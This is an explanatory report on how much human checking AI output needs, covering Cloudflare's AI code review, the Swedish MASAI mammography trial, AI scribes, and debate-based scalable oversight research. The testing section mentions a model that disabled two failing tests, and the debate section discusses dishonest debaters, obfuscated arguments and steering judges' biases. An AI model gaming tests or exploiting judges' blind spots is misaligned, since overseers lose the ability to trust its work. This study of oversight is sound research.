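Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives unusually detailed costs. The internet infrastructure company first tried several existing AI review tools, which worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough for a firm of its size. It then pasted the changed lines into a simple prompt, which produced vague suggestions and invented errors. Its later system uses up to seven AI reviewers that specialise in areas such as security and performance. Each is told what to report and what to ignore, and a coordinating model removes duplicates and doubtful findings. Small changes get fewer reviewers, but any change to security-sensitive files gets all of them.

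| Type of change | Average cost per review | 99% of reviews cost less than |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial (up to 10 lines) | $0.20 | $0.74 |
| Light (up to 100 lines) | $0.67 | $1.95 |
| Full (larger or security-sensitive) | $1.68 | $5.05 |
| All | $1.19 | $4.45 |

In 30 days, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, while the median wait for a first human review had often been hours. The system reviewed each change an average of 2.7 times, because it runs again when the author revises the code. The total cost per change was about $3.25, which would buy about four minutes of an expert's time at the wages in the GDPval study. Another firm would pay slightly more, because Cloudflare counts one model it hosts itself as free.

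Developers' time probably costs more than the computing. The system produced an average of 3.3 findings per change, so if a developer needs three minutes to consider each one, review takes about ten more minutes, worth roughly $8. That is still cheap if the findings are good, but Cloudflare does not report what share were correct or whether human reviewers now spend less time.

Engineers overrode Cloudflare's AI review system on 0.6% of changes, which suggests that it rarely blocks good code for long. But developers seldom need to override it, because it leans towards approval and lets through a change with a single warning. Cloudflare writes that the system does not replace human review. The AI reviewers have trouble judging whether a design is sensible, whether a change will break other systems that depend on the code, and whether the timing of two processes could make them interfere with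 each other.

### How much people still steer at AI laboratories

AI companies were among the first to have AI write most of their code. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

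The two figures could both be true of the same company, because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures how often people had to help. An engineer may explain the problem, reject the first attempt and choose a different design without typing any of the final code. Similarly, in Google's ID migrations, the model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters, but developers wrote or altered 64% of the changes. Neither laboratory's figure measures how long people spend on review, or how closely they read code they didn't have to correct.

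### What tests, types and proofs leave unchecked

Some code is easy to check because a computer can reject the mistakes. In a statically typed language, the compiler tracks whether each value is, for instance, a number or text, and rejects a program that uses one in place of the other. Google finds large automated changes much easier in these languages than in Python or JavaScript, because the compiler catches invalid edits before any tests run. But a value can have the right type and still be wrong, like the 31 that should have been 63.

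Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a model can change the tests along with the code. In the Java experiment by May and colleagues, one model disabled two failing tests. Google's ID migrations needed new tests with larger numbers, so the engineers told the model to write them. When a model writes or changes tests, a reviewer has to read them as well as the code, because the tests will pass if they contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

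Migrations are easier to test than new features because the old program supplies the right answers. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference, much as Google does when it compares programs on Arm and x86 servers. A new feature has no old version, so someone has to decide what it should do.

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to read the code or the proof to know that the specification holds, regardless of their length or which model wrote them. People still have to read the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as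 the input.

Writing a complete specification is manageable for sorting but much harder for a web browser or a payroll system, where people often discover what they want by using the program. None of these methods checks whether the code will be easy to change later. Pete Hodgson, a technology manager whom LeadDev interviewed, thinks AI-written code is solid in its details but mediocre in its design, so it gradually becomes tangled without human judgment. To spot a poor design, a reviewer must understand how the change fits into the rest of the system, which takes much longer than reading a test result.

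## Medicine: single-purpose devices and general models

Hospitals have no equivalent of a compiler to reject a wrong diagnosis, so they need other ways to check AI systems. For a narrow image reader, researchers can do most of this work in advance, with a trial that measures how often the device is wrong and whether people can safely read fewer images. A general model that writes up consultations produces a different text each time, so a clinician has to check every one. The trial takes the same amount of work however many patients the device is later used on, while the time spent checking notes grows with every visit.

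### A trial that cut readings by 44%

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether Transpara, a single-purpose AI system for reading mammograms, could identify examinations that only one radiologist needed to read. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

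*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images before turning the marks on. The 342 examinations on which the software failed received the standard double reading.

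| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that turned out not to be cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Readings per cancer found | 181 | 419 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the true difference could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

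Most of the improvement in detection comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer cancers surfaced later. The next screening would probably have found some of the others, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that often leads to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds should show how much the women benefited.

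The trial counted readings rather than hours. Radiologists may take longer over an examination when they have AI marks to consider, but each reading would have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving. The AI group also had 65 more consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult case, than the standard group, which had about 2,000.

The detection rate may have been higher because people miss fewer targets when they expect to find them. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores so that they would look harder at high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest scores, about 1.2% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

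A radiologist still read every examination and the AI never made the final decision. The method saved work by dropping a second reading, so it would save none in a programme that already uses one reader per examination. Where double reading is standard, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would avoid about 92,000 readings without having to repeat the trial. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

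### AI scribes and the time they save

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, and a language model drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. AI scribes mostly replace typing, dictation and human note-takers, so studies of them show how the work of checking a note compares with writing one, but not what a hospital loses when it gives up a specialised AI device.

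Checking an AI scribe's draft is harder than checking dictation. Dictation software transcribes the clinician's own sentences, so the clinician knows what the text should say. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe also interprets the conversation, so it can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 238 physicians. For two months, one group had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another to Nabla, and a control group to neither scribe. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It fell by 18 seconds in the control group, so Nabla accounts for about 23 seconds of the reduction. EMARKETER's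 *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the reduction with DAX at about 5 seconds more than the control group's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

These averages cover all the physicians' notes, but the physicians used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten. If the scribes made no difference to the other notes, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted and DAX about 15. The preprint of the trial, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports that Nabla users spent 7.8% less time writing than DAX users, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A hospital therefore can't assume that results for one scribe apply to another.

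A second randomized trial found a larger saving. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports on 66 practitioners in two US states who started using a scribe at different times over 24 weeks. They spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes, although they used the scribe for only 38% of their notes. Work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but that drop was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily figures.

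The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe. Access reduced documentation time by 16 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 10%. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about one more patient every two weeks. Those who used it for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation, but they may differ from other clinicians in ways the study could not adjust for.

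### Separating writing from checking

Time spent on notes usually includes both writing and checking, but three other studies from 2026 help to separate the two. Murray, Ha and colleagues filmed nine family doctors in simulated visits (*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*). Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues compared notes that 164 clinicians in 14 emergency departments wrote with and without an AI scribe (*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload, Efficiency*). Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues used computer logs from 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford (*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*).

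| Study | What fell | What stayed level or rose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Typing and handwriting, by 228 seconds a visit | Work after the patient left, up 54 seconds | 62 seconds less per visit, not significant |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Typing, by 722 characters a note | Editing of the draft, up about 10 seconds, not significant | Notes finished hours earlier |
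| Preiksaitis and colleagues | Documentation during the shift, by 73 seconds a visit | Documentation after the shift, up 9 seconds | 57 seconds less in the record system per visit |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Documentation, by 16.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | Other work in the record system, up by an implied 2.6 minutes | 13.4 minutes less in the record system |

Murray and colleagues report a 69% cut in documentation time in simulated visits, but they counted only typing, handwriting and pasting, so the figure leaves out any time doctors spent reading the draft to check it. Work after the visit took 54 seconds longer with a scribe, though up to 29 of those seconds may have been spent waiting for the software to generate the note.

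Kashiouris and colleagues come closest to measuring verification labor alone. They timed the work from the completion of a first draft, whether by the AI scribe or the clinician, until the clinician signed the note. Clinicians took about as long to revise the AI's draft as their own. The AI saved time in producing the draft, since typing 722 characters at 52 words a minute takes nearly three minutes. The researchers did not check whether the finished notes were accurate.

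At Stanford, the scribe would save a physician about 24 minutes over a 20-patient shift if it were used for every patient. Physicians used it for 18% of visits, which works out to between four and five minutes saved per shift. They chose when to use it, and tended to use it for less urgent patients.

The 2.6 minutes in the last row could be due to chance. But The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes Rotenstein and colleagues as suggesting that clinicians may spend some of the time they save on other tasks, including reviewing documentation for accuracy. If so, part of the checking appears in the records as a different activity.

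Clinicians tend to report larger time savings than computer logs show. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, by Harvey, Morita and colleagues, describes a pilot in Hawaii that asked 79 clinicians how long they spent on records outside clinic hours. The share who said eight hours a week or more fell from 32% to 8%. In computer logs for the heaviest users, after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which was not statistically significant, and time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day.

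Clinicians in both randomized trials also reported less exhaustion, and those at UCLA reported a lower workload. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* says that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the lower burnout found in earlier research. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory at the end of the day.

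### What clinicians have to correct

Many drafts need little editing. Clinicians in the Hawaii pilot reported that 21% of the 494 notes they rated needed no changes and 84% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. These are the clinicians' own ratings, so they don't account for any errors the clinicians overlooked.

Clinicians correct AI-drafted notes mostly by adding to them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274, about eight added for each one deleted. Some of the additions were probably examination findings or plans that nobody had said aloud, which no scribe could have recorded. But physicians in the UCLA trial also named omissions among the most common serious inaccuracies, and a clinician has to remember the conversation to notice an omission.

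The best evidence on the quality of unedited drafts comes from a Veterans Health Administration study, described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Researchers gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written the notes, scored the human notes higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

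The comparison probably overstates the difference in everyday use. The human writers had no patients waiting, and some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, another had interfering noise, and in one both people wore masks. The test also scored drafts that nobody had corrected. Its results are strong evidence against signing notes unread, but they only weakly support the claim that the notes in patients' records have become worse.

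Clinicians would have to check a scribe's notes even if it made no errors. The emergency department study estimates that reading the 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. At that speed, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend 15 minutes a day reading notes. Longer notes take more time, and in Hawaii the average note grew by 7% among heavy users.

A large trial could measure how many errors a scribe makes on average, but it would not identify the notes that contain them. Mammography triage works because the score sorts examinations by risk, so a programme can drop the second reader where cancer is least likely. Scribes do not usually provide a tested score of this kind, and a note contains many statements, any of which may be wrong. There is also usually no second reader to drop, because only the clinician who was in the room checks the note.

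### Replacing a narrow reader with a general model

To test replacement directly, researchers would give the same cases to a specialised system and a general model, then time the people who check the results. *An LLM-Based Comparison of Ambient AI Scribes for Clinical Documentation* similarly compares five commercial scribes with a general OpenAI model without medical tuning. Language models scored the notes, but a quality score doesn't measure how long a clinician would need to correct them.

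A general model would have to match the Swedish results. If a screening programme replaced Transpara with a model that described each mammogram in prose, even excellent descriptions would not be enough. Without a tested risk score, the programme would have to go back to two readings of each mammogram and lose the saving of 92,000 readings per 100,000 women.

A general model could instead draft the radiologist's report. The radiologist still has to look at the images, so the draft can save only dictation time:

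Saving = dictation time − time to read the draft − (share of drafts with errors × time to correct one)

Suppose a radiologist looks at an examination for two minutes and dictates the report for one. If a model drafts the report instead, reading the draft takes 20 seconds, and 30% of drafts need a 40-second correction, the radiologist saves an average of 28 seconds out of three minutes, or 16%. A draft that never needed correcting would save 22%. The radiologist could save more by looking at the images less carefully, but would then be more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

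General models have a clearer advantage in labelling old radiology reports for research. A team can describe a new label in a prompt instead of training a classifier, then audit a sample to see whether the error rate is acceptable. The team does not have to check every label, because a few wrong ones rarely matter to a large study and do not affect a patient's treatment.

### Approval for a stated use

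In the United States and the European Union, the maker of a medical device must state what the device is for and supply evidence for that use. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that Transpara has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a European CE mark. Approval to find breast cancer on mammograms does not cover other diseases or other kinds of image, and a significant change to the software normally needs a new review.

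Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed device makers to submit a plan describing what may change in a device and which tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those versions without applying again. This suits narrow devices because a maker can promise a minimum sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of images. Such a promise is much harder to write for a model that can produce any text.

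Neither regulator approves a general language model for medicine as a whole. The rules depend on the seller's stated purpose, so a model may need approval as part of a diagnostic product but not as a general chatbot. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models. These duties cover documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, systemic risks, but not accuracy on any particular medical task.

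US law exempts administrative software from the device rules, and companies have generally sold scribes without FDA approval. UCLA Health notes that health systems are adopting them rapidly, often without rigorous evaluation. The law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption for some software that offers a single recommendation.

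These exemptions shift part of the work of verification from the maker to the clinician. The maker of an image reader has to produce evidence that the device works before selling it, while the seller of an exempt tool can rely on each user to catch the tool's mistakes. Relying on users is reasonable when checking is quick and reliable, but clinicians often miss planted errors in AI drafts, so their review is not equivalent to a trial.

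### Sharing the cost of evidence

Evidence for one use rarely carries over to another, even when both involve mammograms. The Swedish trial tested one maker's AI on one maker's X-ray machines, in a programme that recalls few women. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss, radiologists with AI support found more cancers but saved no readings, because two of them still read every examination. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that another AI system, tested at five screening services, found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. But it would also have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5%. A hospital therefore can't predict a product's effect on workload or recalls from how well it reads mammograms.

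The number of patients needed also depends on how common the disease is. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, researchers need around 246 people who have the disease. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about 7.9 women per 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or a doctor diagnosed before the next round, so a trial would need about 31,000 women to include 246 with cancer. The trial of the retina reader enrolled only 900 people, because retinopathy is far more common among people with diabetes than cancer is among screened women. Testing a general model that read both kinds of image would still require both groups of patients.

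Each added use also brings false alarms. If a model checked for ten unrelated conditions and wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy people for each, about 14% of healthy people would receive at least one false alarm. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, so a broad model could create more work than ten narrow devices that doctors use only when they suspect a particular disease.

The case for a broad model is strongest when many findings appear on the same images. A chest scan can show lung nodules, fractures and blood clots, so one trial could enrol patients once and test the model on all of them. With N findings, a fixed cost F for setting up a trial and a further cost V for establishing the right answers for each finding, the totals are:

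Separate devices = N × (F + V)

One broad model = F + N × V

If setting up a trial takes 2,000 hours and testing each finding takes another 500, ten single-purpose devices need 25,000 hours of work, while a broad model that covers all ten findings in one trial needs 7,000. With the broad model, the hospital also installs and monitors only one system. The broad model saves much less work if the uses involve different patients, such as those having mammograms and those having retinal photographs, because each group needs a separate trial.

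Updates reduce the broad model's advantage, because a change to it may affect all ten findings, while a change to a narrow device affects only one. Suppose each update requires 500 hours of retesting for every finding it could affect. The broad model then needs 5,000 hours per update and the narrow device 500, so four updates eliminate the broad model's 18,000-hour advantage. Its maker can prevent this by updating less often or by showing that most findings need only a quick check.

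A supplier may retire a rented general model before a trial of it can finish. Enrolment alone took 20 months in the Swedish trial, longer than the typical life of Anthropic's 2025 models, and the final results came out nearly five years after the first woman joined. A company that wants this kind of evidence for a general model therefore has to keep its own copy or persuade the supplier to keep that version available.

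Retesting on stored images is much faster, since a new version can process in days images that took years to collect. Researchers can use stored images to check whether the new version finds the same cancers, but not how radiologists will respond to it. In Sweden, radiologists overruled most of Transpara's highest-risk flags, which kept false alarms down. If a new version flagged different women, researchers would need to observe radiologists using it to find out whether they still rejected the right flags.

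## Whether human oversight stays affordable as AI output grows

Human oversight is affordable only if the people doing it have enough hours. If a firm produces V outputs a month, spends an average of m minutes of human time on each, and has H minutes of staff time available, the condition is:

V × m ≤ H

Unchecked outputs count as zero minutes, so a firm can lower its average checking time per output by checking faster or by checking fewer outputs. If volume grows tenfold and the staff stays the same, that average has to fall by 90%. The 17 clerks who check 2 million invoice fields a month at 5 seconds each would have half a second per field at 20 million. Nobody can compare a field with a page that fast, so the firm would have to accept nine in ten fields unchecked or hire about 150 more clerks.

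Slower growth has the same effect over a few years. If output volume rises by 50% a year and review staff by 5%, the time spent reviewing each output has to fall by 30% a year, or 83% over five years.

Most of the savings in documents, software and medicine are smaller than that. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists made 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07, so the same radiologists could screen about 1.8 times as many women. OCBC's system accepted 28% of fields on real invoices at a 5% error target, which would let the same clerks handle 1.4 times as many. On the GDPval tasks, review time alone limits the reduction in human work to 73%. Google's approval process for mechanical code changes saves far more work, since an approver who reads only the 1% that don't match the expected pattern can handle a hundred times the volume. But that works because the edits are almost identical,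 which is seldom true of what a general model writes.

### The case that checking falls behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the whole economy will run into this limit, because computing makes execution cheaper while checking depends on human time and experience. Their model ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In its simplest form, the two costs for task i are:

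Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t / S

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the wage, w, and they can afford to check it when verification costs less than a set budget. K combines computing power with recorded knowledge, t is the time until a task's true outcome is known, and S is the checkers' stock of experience.

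Suppose machines can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 40% are in both groups. Firms could then automate 20% of tasks with no affordable check. This is more than the 10-point difference between 60% and 50% because some of the tasks people can check are ones machines can't yet do. If K doubles, machines can do every task but people can still afford to check only half, so the unchecked share rises from 20% to 50%.

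Firms may skip checks because they keep the savings and bear only part of the losses. Suppose automating a task saves $100, a reliable check costs $80, and an unchecked output has a 1% chance of causing $20,000 of damage. The expected damage is $200. If the firm bears a quarter of it, the firm gains $50 on average by skipping the check and $20 by checking, but skipping the check costs everyone else an average of $150. Checking is more profitable only when the firm bears more than 40% of the damage, which is why Catalini and colleagues want stricter liability rules. The curl maintainers faced a small real case of this problem in 2025, when people could send in AI-written bug reports with almost no effort and leave the checking to volunteers.

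They measure the resulting harm as:

Hidden harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of AI work

Alignment here is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the AI's work follows what people intended. If alignment is 0.98 and people verify half of the work, 1% of the AI's work does hidden harm. Verifying three quarters would allow twice as much AI work for the same total harm.

The other main concern is training, because people learn to check work by doing it, and automation removes the routine tasks that juniors learn on. In the model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate, so halving practice eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of verification. If experience fades by 10% a year, the cost would be about a third higher seven years after practice is halved. Simulated practice could make up the difference, but someone would have to pay for it. Senior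 staff face a related problem, because their corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them.

Some evidence supports this part of the argument. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports research, cited by Catalini and colleagues, that found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by around 16%. Experience also helps people catch mistakes, since false mammogram ratings misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. But a fall in junior employment does not show how skilled future checkers will be, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on pay or hours in Denmark.

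### Whether human limits fix the cost of checking

The widening gap follows largely from how Catalini and colleagues set up the two costs. Computing power appears in the cost to automate but not in the cost to verify, so more computing can only widen the gap unless experience, budgets or feedback times change. They also count a check, such as a unit test, as execution once a machine can do it, so verification includes only the checks that still need a person. A firm could therefore automate 95% of its checking, and verification would still be bound by human limits in their model.

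One measure of the cost to verify an output rises with the wait for the true outcome, on the grounds that someone is liable for an undetected error in the meantime. This differs from the time a person spends checking. A radiologist reads a mammogram in minutes, but a missed cancer may not come to light until the next screening. The reading time matters for staffing and the wait for insurance.

Checking time per output has fallen where firms invested in making checks faster. Mozilla's system filters out bugs it can't reproduce, and highlighting the source of a value means a clerk doesn't have to search for it. Catalini and colleagues recommend this kind of investment, so their pessimism is about what happens if firms neglect it. They have data on how quickly AI is improving at doing the work. In Murray's account, scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 4.4% to 71.7%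 in one year. None of the studies in the three sectors tracks checking time across several generations of models, so there is no comparable trend for checking.

Better output can also take longer to check, as curl's maintainers found when the bug reports they received improved. In such cases, m rises along with V.

### How debate could limit human work

Some theoretical work supports a much more optimistic conclusion. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers while a human judges. Each model benefits from exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge can focus on the disputed point instead of checking the whole problem. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

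*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyzes how much human judgment is needed to check a model's work through debate. Its example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but experts can't read every draft in full. One model sets out its reasoning step by step, an opposing model picks out a step it predicts a human would reject, and a person rules on that step alone. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgments per task stays constant however long the computation is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the judge does far less work than the debaters, and the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing.

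Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count something slightly different, the number of bits the judge has to read. A bit is a single 0 or 1. Imagine a calculation with 1,024 steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one:

1. Alice, one of the models, writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob, her opponent, names a step he believes is wrong. This takes 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024.
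3. The judge reads Bob's 10 bits, the result Alice gave for that step, and its two inputs, which makes 13 bits in all.
4. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, Alice loses.

In a debate over a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Doubling the number of steps adds one bit, and a million steps need about 23. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input size n. For an input of a million bits, log₂(n) is about 20. Most of the bits the judge reads only locate the step to check, which software could handle, leaving the person to judge that one step.

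The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who reads each bit correctly. The 2023 result doesn't assume unlimited computing power, but it requires reasoning that a person could have checked in full given enough time. It also requires the models to predict human judgments well enough to know which steps a person would reject, and real models may fail at this. A dishonest debater may construct an "obfuscated argument", a long argument whose flaw neither side can find. Whether debates between actual language models need so few queries is an open question, as the 2026 paper acknowledges.

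### Claims that depend on every detail

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where Bob doesn't know where the error is. Alice claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and puts the share at two thirds. If the true share is half or less, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these when he picks at random from the papers she counted. Eleven random picks raise that to about 96%, whether the field has a hundred papers or ten thousand.

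Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that 50 of 99 papers support her. If she is wrong about even one, she loses her majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he does. Otherwise, the debate moves to a paper he picks, which Alice may have to break down further.

The human work can still take many hours. If each claim splits into 99 at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of succeeding at each level, one run has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a lie. Reaching a 95% chance then takes 191 runs with one human judgment each, or about 16 hours at five minutes a judgment. That could be worthwhile for a research project but not for an invoice. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it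 treats human judgment as a black box.

Debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and neither condition may hold. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents methods that do without the second model. They work when a result would still hold if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. If it would hold with 1% wrong, the checker needs on the order of 100 judgments, much as in an audit sample. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the checker has to verify them all. A survey average is robust to a small share of errors, but a payment total is not, since any wrong amount changes it.

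### Judges who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human error. In their protocol, a person tests a language model's claim by putting a series of checks to the model, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it after enough passes. More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also make the person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake.

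When a claim must pass every check by a person, the range of workable numbers of checks can be very narrow. Suppose the targets are to accept at least 90% of true claims and at most 5% of false ones, and each check passes a true claim 98% of the time and a false claim half the time. Five checks meet both targets, accepting 90% of true claims and 3% of false ones. Four checks accept more than 5% of false claims, and six accept fewer than 90% of true ones. If true claims pass each check only 97% of the time, no number of checks meets both targets. Breaking a review into small steps helps when it makes each step much easier to judge. Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol only with language models in the human's place, so they did not measure how reliable people are at such steps.

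Judges' systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members have different blind spots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also identifies such errors as a weak point of debate.

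The largest recent experiment with human judges supports debate but also shows that it still needs much improvement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. In a comparison called consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

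| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time. People started below that, partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to begin with a wrong belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy to slightly better than guessing, but they still chose the wrong answer 42% of the time. Voting did better but takes several people's time for each question. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

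Style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two models. When one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

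Experiments with weak AI judges are cheaper to run and help identify when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds after the first critique added no measurable benefit. If that holds for human judges, they could skip most of the transcript. But Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and others on four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

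In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models look for the source of their disagreement and let either adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. However, once the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mostly on the models and very little on the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest. If both models agreed on a false answer, the judge would probably accept it.

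### Supervising training and checking deployed outputs

These theoretical results all limit the human work per task, but not the number of tasks (V in the affordability condition). The table compares how human hours change as output grows, assuming the theory holds in practice.

| What people do | Ten times as many outputs | Each output ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Read every output in full | Ten times the hours | Ten times the hours |
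| Judge one disputed step in every output | Ten times the hours | About the same |
| Read a random sample in full | About the same | Ten times the hours |
| Judge debates during training only | About the same until the next training run | About the same |

The 2023 debate paper states that people judge debates during training, when their verdicts teach the models to argue honestly. Once the system is in use, the models still debate, but no human takes part, and the user can trust the answer unless the opposing model points out a flaw.

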